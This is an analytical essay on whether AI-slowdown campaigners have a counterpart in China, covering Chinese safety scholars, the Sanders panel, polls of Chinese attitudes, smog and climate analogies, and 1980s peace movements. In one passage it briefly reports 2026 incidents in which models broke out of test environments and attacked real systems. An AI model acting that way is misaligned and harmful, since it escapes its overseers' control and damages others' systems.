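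According to Singer and colleagues, the scholars saw Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 and wanted one too. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute, and Zeng announced his own network that June. The government combined the main candidates, which meant it did not have to choose one. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu all helped build the combined body.

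According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by the same researchers, Fu has said that the association has government support, and an official of the state's economic planning agency has confirmed it. Tsinghua describes the association as "representing China". Although scholars may have started it, the association is not an independent group, because it includes government research centres and speaks for the country.

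The association's main job is to talk to foreigners. Like Velikhov's committee, it gives them a counterpart, in this case a contact in Beijing for foreign AI safety institutes. Its name changes with the audience, since safety comes before development in English and after it in Chinese. In October 2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

The association can bring people together and put subjects on the agenda. It hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes, and in its founding document it calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may threaten human existence. It also got Chinese companies to renew their voluntary safety promises, though DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign the second. Some members test AI models for dangerous abilities,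 but the association itself had no such role when Singer and colleagues studied it. They found no sign that it could impose safety requirements on a Chinese company.

It was more active by July 2026, when more than 70 people from China and abroad attended a closed session it held in Shanghai. Yao presented his team's new work on automatic safety testing. He said the main risks were misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Participants discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards.

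### Senator Sanders looks for a counterpart

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion at the US Capitol with two scientists from North American universities and two scholars in China, Zeng and Xue, who joined by video at seven in the morning, Beijing time. The event was an attempt to show Americans that people in China were worried too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four agreed that the best-known warnings about human extinction were not exaggerated. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the adversary argument, saying it made no sense to allow chatbots that harm children just because of China.

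In a transcript published by the newsletter Pekingnology, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough, and no practical method for doing so. Xue called the idea of an American-Chinese AI race an "inaccurate narrative", because companies from many countries might compete in the future. He proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards and technology. Asked what China was doing, he described a government that balances innovation with safety, updates its rules quickly and avoids heavy punishment where it can. This was close to the official account, but he added that the system still had weaknesses. His institute later published that admission on its website, in Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address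 Global Challenges* (2026).

Neither man said whether Chinese companies would stop if American ones did, the question that matters most to people who believe the adversary argument. Although they could not have promised that Chinese companies would stop, they might have said whether they thought it likely.

The event did not stop the criticism. Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". This was unfair to Xue and Zeng, who are working academics, but it had some basis, since Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng has served on it. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Guests who were more independent of the Chinese government might have answered Fox's accusation,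 but not Bessent's objection, which applies to any foreign country, however sincere its scientists are.

Responsible Statecraft wrote that Sanders was then the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the danger. He lined up Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for a private briefing of senators that September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*; none of the three was from China.

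### How independent the scholars are

| Scholar | Main posts | A warning made or published in China |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two Tsinghua schools | AI will eliminate humanity if people do nothing (World AI Conference, 2024) |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at Renmin University; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | A six-month pause was necessary but too short (Wenhui Bao, 2023) |
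| Xue Lan | Dean of two Tsinghua institutes; chair of a national expert committee | People must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without them (People's Daily, 2026) |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of a Tsinghua AI institute | Developers should delay the release of some models that are good at hacking (Chinese text of the London statement, 2026) |

Chinese scholars who warn that AI could escape human control no longer depart from the official line, since TC260 and Qiushi have published the same warning. But Zeng spoke to the Security Council about extinction 14 months before the first official framework and more than three years before the Qiushi essay. In 2021 an advisory committee chaired by Xue asked that AI always remain under human control, and Xi told the Shanghai conference almost exactly the same thing in 2026. Xi's speechwriters may have learned from the scholars, or Xue's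 committee may have used a phrase that officials already liked.

The government has not, however, adopted the calls to slow down or stop. Even the Qiushi essay did not ask for a slowdown, as jacquesthibs points out. In April 2026, Chinese scientific associations issued an initiative that praised China for balancing development with security and asked for AI to serve the well-being of humanity. A government spokesperson could have said nearly everything in China Daily's account of it.

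Even so, the party's newspapers have given the scholars space. At the end of July 2026, People's Daily published a long interview with Xue, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and the party's ability to learn. He also called loss of control the most worrying kind of AI risk, and said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue stopped short of calling for one and talked instead about AI that keeps improving itself until nobody knows how capable it will become.

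Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, as did Zeng. By 2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. That view is closer to the government's position. He may have changed his mind, or the subject may have become awkward for him, but he never disowned the letter.

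The same newsletter gives some evidence that the warnings are not meant only for foreigners. Its author found that Huang and two other senior scientists, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, made most of their remarks in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences in talks that were not publicised abroad. In one such remark, Zhang Bo said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and should restrict them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in the journal Science co-written by Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Tsinghua translated it into Chinese for its readers, which would be odd if the only aim was to impress Americans.

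All four scholars in the table depend on institutions that the party can influence. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and a university's research priorities have to fit the country's. Xi praised Yao in a public letter in 2024, which probably gives him some protection but also something to lose. Three of the four work at Tsinghua, where Lao Dongyan's professorship did not protect her.

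Brian Tse comes closer to being an outsider. He founded Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and was one of the first to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal for limits on AI. The appeal's *Individual Signatories* also lists the head of PauseAI's American branch. But Concordia publishes research with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and holds a forum at the government's World AI Conference, so it too needs official goodwill.

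No scholar in these statements accuses a named Chinese laboratory of recklessness or asks Beijing to slow its own AI programme. Zeng came closest in Wenhui Bao in 2023. He named no companies, but readers in Shanghai could easily have thought of Chinese ones. Xue, also without naming anyone, told People's Daily that society could not let the companies that build large models push it along without a say in the direction.

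Chinese researchers publish test results for named models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia assessed the dangers of Chinese and foreign systems. Publishing a table of scores is probably a safer way to criticise a national champion than giving a newspaper interview. These researchers may also say more in private, as Velikhov did.

### Promising signals or permitted diplomacy

MIRI treats the scholars' warnings as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. Its July 2026 memo quotes Zeng, Yao and Xue in the same list as Xi and Premier Li Qiang. Grouping them together makes the government look closer to supporting a halt than it is, because Zeng wants to stop superintelligence and Xi has asked only for AI to stay under control.

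A more cautious version of MIRI's view has some support. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, believe the association's experts are genuinely concerned. They also think a 2025 speech by Xi suggests that these experts may be influencing the leadership. At the Shanghai conference in 2026, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The joke appears in a set of reports by visitors to the conference, who mostly heard less encouraging things.

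*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories as mostly treating safety as a matter of obeying the rules. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The laboratories gave loss of control little priority, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin concluded that proposals about runaway AI were unlikely to get far in China, and that joint work against hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons had a better chance. Three months earlier, the London signatories had concentrated on hackers and biological attacks.

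The sceptics can also point to what the signatories do. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, which proposed a ban on AI that can improve itself autonomously. In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The company might still have people approve each step, but its plan is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the statement. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped to start the dialogues, also signed the statement. Less than three months later, Zhang (2024) published *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), which listed agents that can upgrade and optimise themselves to a high degree among the main directions for large models. The essay also offered proposals for governing AI.

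Western signatories show the same gap between what people sign and what their companies do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and carried on building more powerful models. This gap is therefore poor evidence that the Chinese signatures in particular are diplomacy. It is better evidence that a signature alone doesn't restrain anyone in either country.

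The state's motives are easier to doubt than the scholars'. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, and that its priority at home was economic growth. That would explain why the association focuses on international audiences and lacks power over Chinese companies. But a government can allow sincere people to speak because they are useful to it, as the Soviet leadership did with Velikhov. Zeng's record is hard to explain as diplomacy alone, since he used a Shanghai newspaper in 2023 to support a pause, when the government had not asked for one and had little to gain from his support.

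Zeng's remark about slowing down and Xue's about the pause button came before September 2026, when the foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown. A scholar who repeats either remark now contradicts the government more openly, and an editor at People's Daily would have more reason to cut it.

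## Chinese public opinion on AI and whether it can press the state

The Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation that Zeng Yi runs in Beijing, asked a Chinese sample about the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. Zeng thought a six-month pause was necessary, but most respondents did not want one. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report that 27.4% supported a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month halt to all research into large AI models. If each person could choose only one answer, about a third wanted some kind of pause.

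In the same poll, 90.81% wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. A person could easily support this and still want AI to develop as fast as possible, because a safety framework would require people to give up very little and the Chinese government was already promising one.

Nick Corvino and Boshen Li put a similar question to students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. From 18 to 20 April 2024 they collected 1,028 valid responses through online forums that only current students can use. When they asked about pausing large-scale AI systems "for at least six months worldwide", 35% were in favour, 43% were against, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The polling firm YouGov had found 58 to 61% support among Americans the year before, depending on the wording. A worldwide pause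 would also bind America, and presumably fewer students would have supported one that applied only to China.

Only 17% of the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% were not. As a likely cause of human extinction, they ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked AI last in a similar poll. However, when Corvino and Li asked which of several AI risks concerned the students most, existential risk came second in first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. And 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

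These students will probably have more influence than most people their age, and some will build AI systems. The third of them who support a pause are a sizeable minority. But both polls predate the incidents of 2026, in which models broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. The larger international surveys since then have mostly covered general attitudes to AI, so they cannot show whether support for a pause has grown.

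### Benefits, risks and the wording of questions

In the most widely quoted comparison, 69% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, against 35% in the United States. Wang cites it in her article on the missing resistance to AI. The figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each country.

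The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general. They then asked each person to compare the benefits and risks "for you personally". Many of the answers behind the 69% therefore concern fairly ordinary uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and don't show what people think about superintelligence.

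In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a short summary of the Chinese results, 10% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. That leaves about a fifth who thought the two were balanced. Two thirds were still at least moderately concerned about negative outcomes, though this was the lowest share of any country in the study.

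Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws its international comparisons from this study and from a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted in March and April 2025. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. According to Zilan Qian, writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, more than 85% of respondents in China agreed, compared with less than 45% in the United States. The Chinese data are harder to check than the rest because Ipsos supplied them to Stanford separately and may not have included them in its published reports.

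| Survey | When and who | What people judged | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino and Li | April 2024; 1,028 elite students | AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% agreed | Not included |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025; about 1,000 adults in each country | Whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks for them personally | 69% | 35% |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March and April 2025; adults in 30 countries | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | More than 85% agreed | Less than 45% agreed |

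The public relations firm Edelman found a similar gap in its 2025 Trust Barometer, in which 72% of people in China and 32% in the United States said they trusted AI. Chinese respondents were more positive about AI than American ones in all three surveys (Melbourne, Ipsos and Edelman), but how positive they are is less certain. The Ipsos figure is at least 16 points higher than the Melbourne one, although the surveys took place only a few months apart. The wording probably explains much of this difference. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, while the Melbourne team let them answer that benefits and risks were equal.

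Some Chinese respondents may also agree with almost any statement in a poll. In a nine-country survey on military AI, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), more than 900 people in China rated statements from 1 to 7. They tended to agree that machines must never decide over life and death without human control, with an average of 5.49. But when asked how appropriate it was for an AI defence system to destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, they gave an average of 4.98, almost a point above the midpoint. Respondents may have treated defence as a special case, but the first answer still doesn't prove that the Chinese public insists on human control.

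In the Melbourne study, 63% of Chinese respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, and 69% thought the current safeguards were sufficient. In the United States, a third or less thought the safeguards were sufficient. Chinese people who want the government to control AI mostly seem to believe that it already does, which gives them little reason to demand more.

### Who answers online surveys

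About 76% of the Chinese respondents in the Melbourne study had a university degree, while only about 15% of China's population had any higher education in the 2020 census. The respondents were also more urban than the country, and 10% were over 65 instead of the expected 17%. Stanford HAI warns about this problem with online surveys in emerging economies generally.

Gillespie and colleagues found that differences in age and education could not explain the differences between countries, which is a good reason to accept that the contrast with America is real. But a statistical adjustment can't show what people who never join an online survey panel think, such as an elderly farmer or a construction worker with no free time. Across the whole study, younger, richer and university-educated people trusted AI more. If the same is true within China, a more representative sample would probably be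 less enthusiastic, though nobody knows by how much.

### Enthusiasm and the fear of being left behind

Qian thinks that much of what pollsters record as Chinese optimism is fear. She begins with the late 1990s, when the government closed, merged or restructured unprofitable state enterprises. More than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. Many of them had depended on their work unit for housing, medical care, pensions and their children's schooling as well as wages. Meanwhile, people in southern coastal cities were getting rich.

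Officials presented these changes as inevitable, and people came to believe that those who failed had adapted too slowly. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. People once saw learning English as the last bus, and later learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, despite repeated government warnings about its security.

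Someone who feels this way could truthfully tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, just as a parent in 2001 might have said that English was beneficial without enjoying it or ever using it. Qian argues that questions about whether people trust or accept AI can't distinguish excitement from the belief that they have no choice. She notes that 49% of Chinese respondents in the KPMG study expected AI to replace jobs, though nearly all of them accepted its use at work. She thinks they rush to use AI because they are afraid of it.

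Her criticism of the survey questions is convincing, but the history is a less convincing explanation of why Chinese and American answers differ. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees around the world whether they would be left behind if they did not use AI at work, about half said yes, so the fear is not unique to China. Average worry about AI also fell slightly in China between 2022 and 2024, while it rose in all 16 other countries for which they had figures from both years. Fear of missing out is different from worry about AI, but if Chinese respondents were mainly anxious, the surveys would probably show more worry.

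People who fear being left behind can also want a slowdown. A worker who studies AI every evening because her colleagues do might be relieved if everyone could stop, but she might object if China stopped and America did not. Pollsters could test this by asking about both situations, but the surveys described above did not cover both.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

Even a well-worded survey question gets misleading answers if people are afraid to be honest. Preference falsification means expressing an opinion, in public or to a pollster, that differs from one's private view. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many participants. Each person who disliked the government had seen only the apparent loyalty of everyone else.

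Corvino and Li knew that this might affect their survey. It was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and they may have worried that someone could trace their answers. Corvino and Li thought the questions about regulation and cooperation with America were the most political, and on both the majority gave an answer the government would like. But more students ranked surveillance as the most concerning AI risk than any other, though they could have chosen a different one if they were determined to please the authorities.

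How much people would hide about AI depends on which opinions they think are dangerous, and Chinese media's treatment of foreign warnings gives some indication of which those are. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analysed 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on superintelligence. In 85% of cases the Chinese writers took no position on the essay's content, and many repeated its warnings in full. Two of the essays probably each reached more than a million readers through this coverage.

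But only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between America and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. One financial news company translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The researcher thinks editors and writers mostly made these cuts themselves, partly from caution and partly because their readers were more interested in technology. They evidently felt safe saying that AI might escape human control, but not repeating criticism of the party.

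A survey respondent might make much the same distinction. It should be fairly safe to say that AI could be dangerous, or even that the world should slow down, as Zeng did in China Daily. It would be riskier to say that the Chinese government is wrong to build AI so quickly.

Researchers can estimate hidden opinions with a list experiment. Suppose they want to know how many people privately agree that China should slow down its AI development. They randomly divide 200 people into two groups of 100. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and each person says how many are true of them, not which ones. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I think China should slow down its AI development".

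Say the first group's answers add up to 160, an average of 1.6, and the second group's add up to 200, an average of 2.0. Because chance decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should apply about equally often in both. The extra 40 must come from the added statement, so about 40% of people agree with it. If only 15% agree when the researchers ask them directly, about 25% are hiding their opinion. (All these numbers are invented.)

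Nobody can tell what an individual thinks from an answer of "two", so people can safely answer honestly. Someone who agrees with all four statements does reveal his view, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all apply to the same person. The method is also less precise than a direct question. With 500 people in each group, a typical margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for asking the same 1,000 people directly. Some people may still not trust the researchers.

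Political scientists have found much lower support for China's government in list experiments, which ask about it indirectly, than in ordinary polls. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that support was about 25 percentage points lower on each of four measures when they asked indirectly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick reported in The China Quarterly in 2024 that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70% in list experiments.

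The AI surveys above used direct questions, so there is no comparable estimate for AI. People probably have less reason to lie about a chatbot than about the party. But even if they exaggerated their enthusiasm just as much, subtracting 25 points from the Melbourne figure of 69% would leave 44%, which is still higher than the American 35%. Preference falsification could therefore be hiding many Chinese sceptics, and the Chinese public could still be less sceptical than the American one.

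### Smog and the state's response

An accurate poll would matter much more to foreign campaigners if Chinese opinion could change what the government does. People who cannot form independent groups have few ways to press the government over a complaint. Air pollution is the best example of a complaint that seems to have influenced the government anyway.

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of PM2.5, particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. The city's index left them out. In late 2011, after a spell of thick smog, the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his millions of followers on the social media site Weibo whether the authorities should publish the figures too. Tens of thousands of people voted, more than 90% of them in favour, and Beijing started publishing the readings in January 2012. A year later the embassy's monitor recorded 886 micrograms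 per cubic metre, about 35 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline at the time.

In September 2013 the government told Beijing and its neighbouring provinces to cut PM2.5 by about a quarter by 2017. Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution the following March. Officials closed factories, restricted coal burning and took old vehicles off the road. Beijing's annual average PM2.5 fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017.

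Chai Jing, a former state television journalist, released her documentary *Under the Dome* on 28 February 2015, when this clean-up was well under way. She explained where the smog came from and why state-owned energy companies had been able to avoid stricter rules. The film drew more than 100 million views within days, and the new environment minister, Chen Jining, thanked her for it. But about a week after its release, the authorities had Chinese websites remove it.

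The film came out 17 months after the pollution plan, so it can't have caused the plan. The earlier anger may well have, but the government faced other pressures too. Senior officials and their children breathed the same air, foreign companies struggled to persuade staff to move to Beijing, and burning less coal suited the leadership's plans for a more modern economy. The removal of the film suggests that the leaders wanted cleaner air but did not want a journalist to decide how the public discussed it.

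Opinion about smog was also better organised than opinion about AI. The environmentalist Ma Jun ran an institute in Beijing that published data on polluting companies, and the authorities tolerated this. From January 2015, a revised law allowed some registered environmental groups to sue polluters. Wang finds nothing comparable for AI.

### Climate change as a forecast harm

Climate change is a better comparison for loss of control than smog, which people could see, because it was still mainly a forecast when the Chinese government first had to take a position on it. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, describes how officials went from resisting foreign demands on climate to treating the problem as their own.

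China officially took climate change seriously from the beginning, and in 1988 it was a founding member of the United Nations panel of climate scientists. But its leaders feared that binding emissions limits would slow the economy when power shortages were common. As late as 2007, President Hu Jintao said that rich countries should cut their emissions first. Some Chinese commentators called the issue a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back, much as the Global Times later accused Amodei of a Cold War tactic.

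Chan puts the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects of climate change on China and reported in 2006 that it was already threatening ecosystems and food supplies. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan. Talk of a conspiracy then faded, possibly because censors removed it. Chan concludes that Chinese leaders will act on AI safety when they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He adds that they can take the larger risks seriously without believing that superintelligence is close.

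On this account, a forecast can change Chinese policy. But Chan credits the change to officials and their experts, and hardly mentions ordinary people when explaining it. If AI follows the same path, a government study of what runaway AI could do to China would matter more than a survey of public opinion. The insider scientists could help write such a study.

The comparison is also too encouraging in one respect. China's leaders could act on climate change and make the country richer at the same time, whereas a government that slowed down AI would have to give up some growth. Clean technology gave China a huge export industry and reduced its dependence on imported oil, yet its emissions continued to rise for years afterwards. Chan argues that energy security can't fully explain China's climate policy, because the country is also trying to move away from coal, which it has plenty of.

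### Robotaxis, lost jobs and the courts

Unemployment is the AI problem most likely to become as widespread a complaint as smog. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in almost all the countries they studied worried most about cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, but China was one of five where job loss ranked first or tied for first. Youth unemployment there is close to 17%, according to Qian. However, Stanford HAI lists China among the few countries where people were relatively hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. People in China may expect AI to destroy some jobs and improve others.

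In the summer of 2024, taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan complained that Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, was taking their passengers by charging very low fares. A local taxi company asked the authorities to limit the number of driverless cars. Many people discussed the dispute online. Some sympathized with the drivers, and others complained that the cars kept blocking traffic. Baidu nevertheless kept expanding the service in Wuhan and elsewhere.

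Workers have done better in court. Wang mentions a recent case in which a Chinese court ruled that a company acted illegally when it fired an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job. Many people discussed the ruling as an example of how to balance innovation with worker protection. It helps an individual employee who can afford to sue, and it might make some companies replace people more slowly. But it doesn't restrict AI development, and nothing suggests the judges wanted it to.

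The government can respond to complaints like these without changing its AI policy. It can retrain workers, compensate them or tell companies to move more gradually, as it tried to do in the 1990s with tax breaks and re-employment centres. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might therefore be satisfied with a measure that does nothing about loss of control.

### Why a forecast is harder to act on

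Anyone in Beijing could see the smog from a window and check pollution readings on a phone. People could tell something was wrong without trusting an expert or a foreign company, and they knew their neighbours could see it too. Loss of control over AI, by contrast, is a prediction about systems that few people understand, and many of the experts making that prediction work for the companies that build the systems.

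Many people in China evidently don't believe the prediction. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China says that when the topic of an intelligence explosion comes up in their Weibo posts, "people don't think it's possible... they think it's years ahead." The professor adds that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications. This is one person's impression, but it fits the students' low ranking of AI as a cause of extinction, and European researchers in the same study reported similar doubts in their own countries.

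Officials could also measure their progress against smog. They could close some factories, check the air monitors, and close more if the air was still dirty. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping control, so the public would have no simple way to check a government's claim that it had dealt with the danger.

A serious AI accident in China could make the danger visible to everyone, and officials might then respond as quickly as they did to the smog of 2013. But Beijing had years of bad air before the government acted, and the damage was largely reversible. People who warn about loss of control of AI doubt that anyone would have that much time or could undo the harm.

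## What a counterpart can and cannot show

Western campaigners who look for a counterpart in China will find scholars in official posts who warn about AI, and polls in which a large minority favours a pause, but no known group that campaigns for one. The table compares this evidence with the main cases from the 1980s, using the American freeze campaign as a benchmark.

| Case | Independent of its government? | Visible to outsiders? | Speaks for others? | Reaches those who decide? |
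|---|---|---|---|---|
| American freeze campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 72% support in 1983 polls | Yes, though the government refused a freeze |
| Soviet Peace Committee | No | Yes | Claimed 80 million supporters; nobody could check | Yes, but only to carry out policy |
| Moscow Trust Group | Yes | Yes, through foreign reporters | A few dozen people who took risks; wider support unknown | No |
| East German church groups | Mostly, though the church held them back | Yes | 2,000 to 5,000 activists | Through church leaders, but not on missiles |
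| Dialogue (Hungary) | Partly | Yes | A few hundred followers | Briefly, through the official Peace Council |
| Freedom and Peace (Poland) | Yes | Yes | About 10,000 signatures | On conscription, but not on missiles |
| Charter 77 (Czechoslovakia) | Yes | Yes | More than 1,000 signatories, who disagreed about missiles | No |
| Velikhov's committee | No | In its publications, but not in its private advice | No | Yes, including Gorbachev |
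| Sakharov | Yes | Yes, even from exile | Only himself | Perhaps, in 1987 |
| Chinese scholars who warn about AI | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Perhaps on how officials describe the risk; no sign of it on the pace of development |
| Chinese public opinion | Uncertain, since people may not answer freely | Only through surveys | Best for educated city dwellers | On smog, probably; no known case on the pace of AI |

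In the Soviet bloc, hardly anyone was independent and also had access to decisions about weapons. Sakharov in 1987 is the one possible exception, and he already had a Nobel Prize and the attention of the world's press. The Chinese scholars most resemble Velikhov, although Zeng Yi has gone further in public than Velikhov did by supporting a slowdown that would also bind his own country.

### The argument that campaigners need a counterpart

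People who think a movement for restraint needs a counterpart usually reason like this:

1. Voters at home fear one-sided restraint.
2. A counterpart in the rival country eases that fear.
3. Voters believe a counterpart only if it is independent of the rival government.
4. So a movement without an independent counterpart will fail.

There is plenty of evidence that the fear exists, at least among politicians. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that America could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. Dario Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not join in. Qi (2026) reports both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, for Chinese readers of the state-run Global Times.

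Some of the fear has paid promoters. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in an advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a long industry effort, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, mentions a report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat. The fear may still be reasonable, but scientists in Beijing are unlikely to change the minds of people who make money from the race.

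It is much harder to show that a counterpart eases the fear. Bernie Sanders's panel with Zeng and Xue Lan in April 2026 was close to a direct test, and his opponents only became angrier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the invitation to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, how to run the economy, according to Domino Theory. Sanders's answer, quoted in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), was that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down too. This is a good defence of talking to Chinese scientists, but it gives a worried voter no reason to believe that China would slow down.

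Bessent and Fox News were never likely to change their minds, but undecided voters may have reacted differently. A pollster could test this cheaply by showing half of a random sample a warning from an American scientist and the other half the same warning from a Chinese scientist. If the second group were more willing to support a slowdown, the difference would be due to the counterpart.

The freeze campaign also suggests that campaigners can ease the fear without a counterpart. Randall Forsberg persuaded peace campaigners to ask for restraint by both superpowers, and most Americans supported the demand at a time when the only independent Soviet peace group, the Trust Group, had a few dozen active members. Few of those Americans can have supported a freeze because of anything the group did.

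### Independent of whom

Fox News objected to Xue partly because he teaches at "CCP-funded Tsinghua University". China's leading universities are all public, so this standard would exclude nearly every prominent Chinese scientist. It also makes the adversary argument impossible to answer with Chinese voices, because critics call anyone the state allows to speak a mouthpiece and never hear of the people it silences.

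Zeng proposed another standard during the panel. In the transcript published by Pekingnology, he wants scientists who speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit", and he counts all four speakers among them. He meant independence from companies, and by that measure he is more independent than Amodei, whose company gains or loses billions of dollars depending on what governments do about AI. An American voter mostly worries about the Chinese state's influence on Zeng, while a Chinese reader may worry more about investors' influence on Amodei, and both concerns are reasonable.

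A speaker's independence matters most when they report what people in a closed country want, because outsiders have no other way to check the report. It hardly matters for claims outsiders can check, such as the Velikhov committee's calculations about missile defence or the seismic readings of 1986.

### Three different conclusions

Someone who sees a counterpart in a rival country may draw any of three conclusions:

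- people there share the fear;
- they can put pressure on their rulers;
- their rulers will keep an agreement.

Campaigners and their critics often treat these as one question, but each needs its own evidence. The Trust Group was some evidence that Soviet citizens shared Western fears of the arms race, and its fate was strong evidence that they could not press the government. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev was not evidence of public opinion. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty to scrap medium-range missiles, and he complied with it, although no Soviet movement had been able to demand one.

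The adversary argument depends on the last conclusion. An American who believes China will not slow down is predicting what the Chinese leadership will do, and could accept that half of Chinese people are terrified of AI without changing that prediction.

### An invented example

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. All the numbers in this example are invented.

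Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the public in a repressive country wants restraint. An official peace body then calls for peace. There was a 95% chance it would do so whatever the public wanted, because its job is to support government policy. The observer has therefore learned nothing about what the public wants, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

Now suppose that a small group forms despite the police. The observer thinks this would happen with probability 0.30 if public demand is real and 0.05 if it is not. Multiplying each figure by the 50% starting point gives 0.15 and 0.025. The new belief is the share of the total that comes from real demand:

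0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.025) = 0.857, or about 86%.

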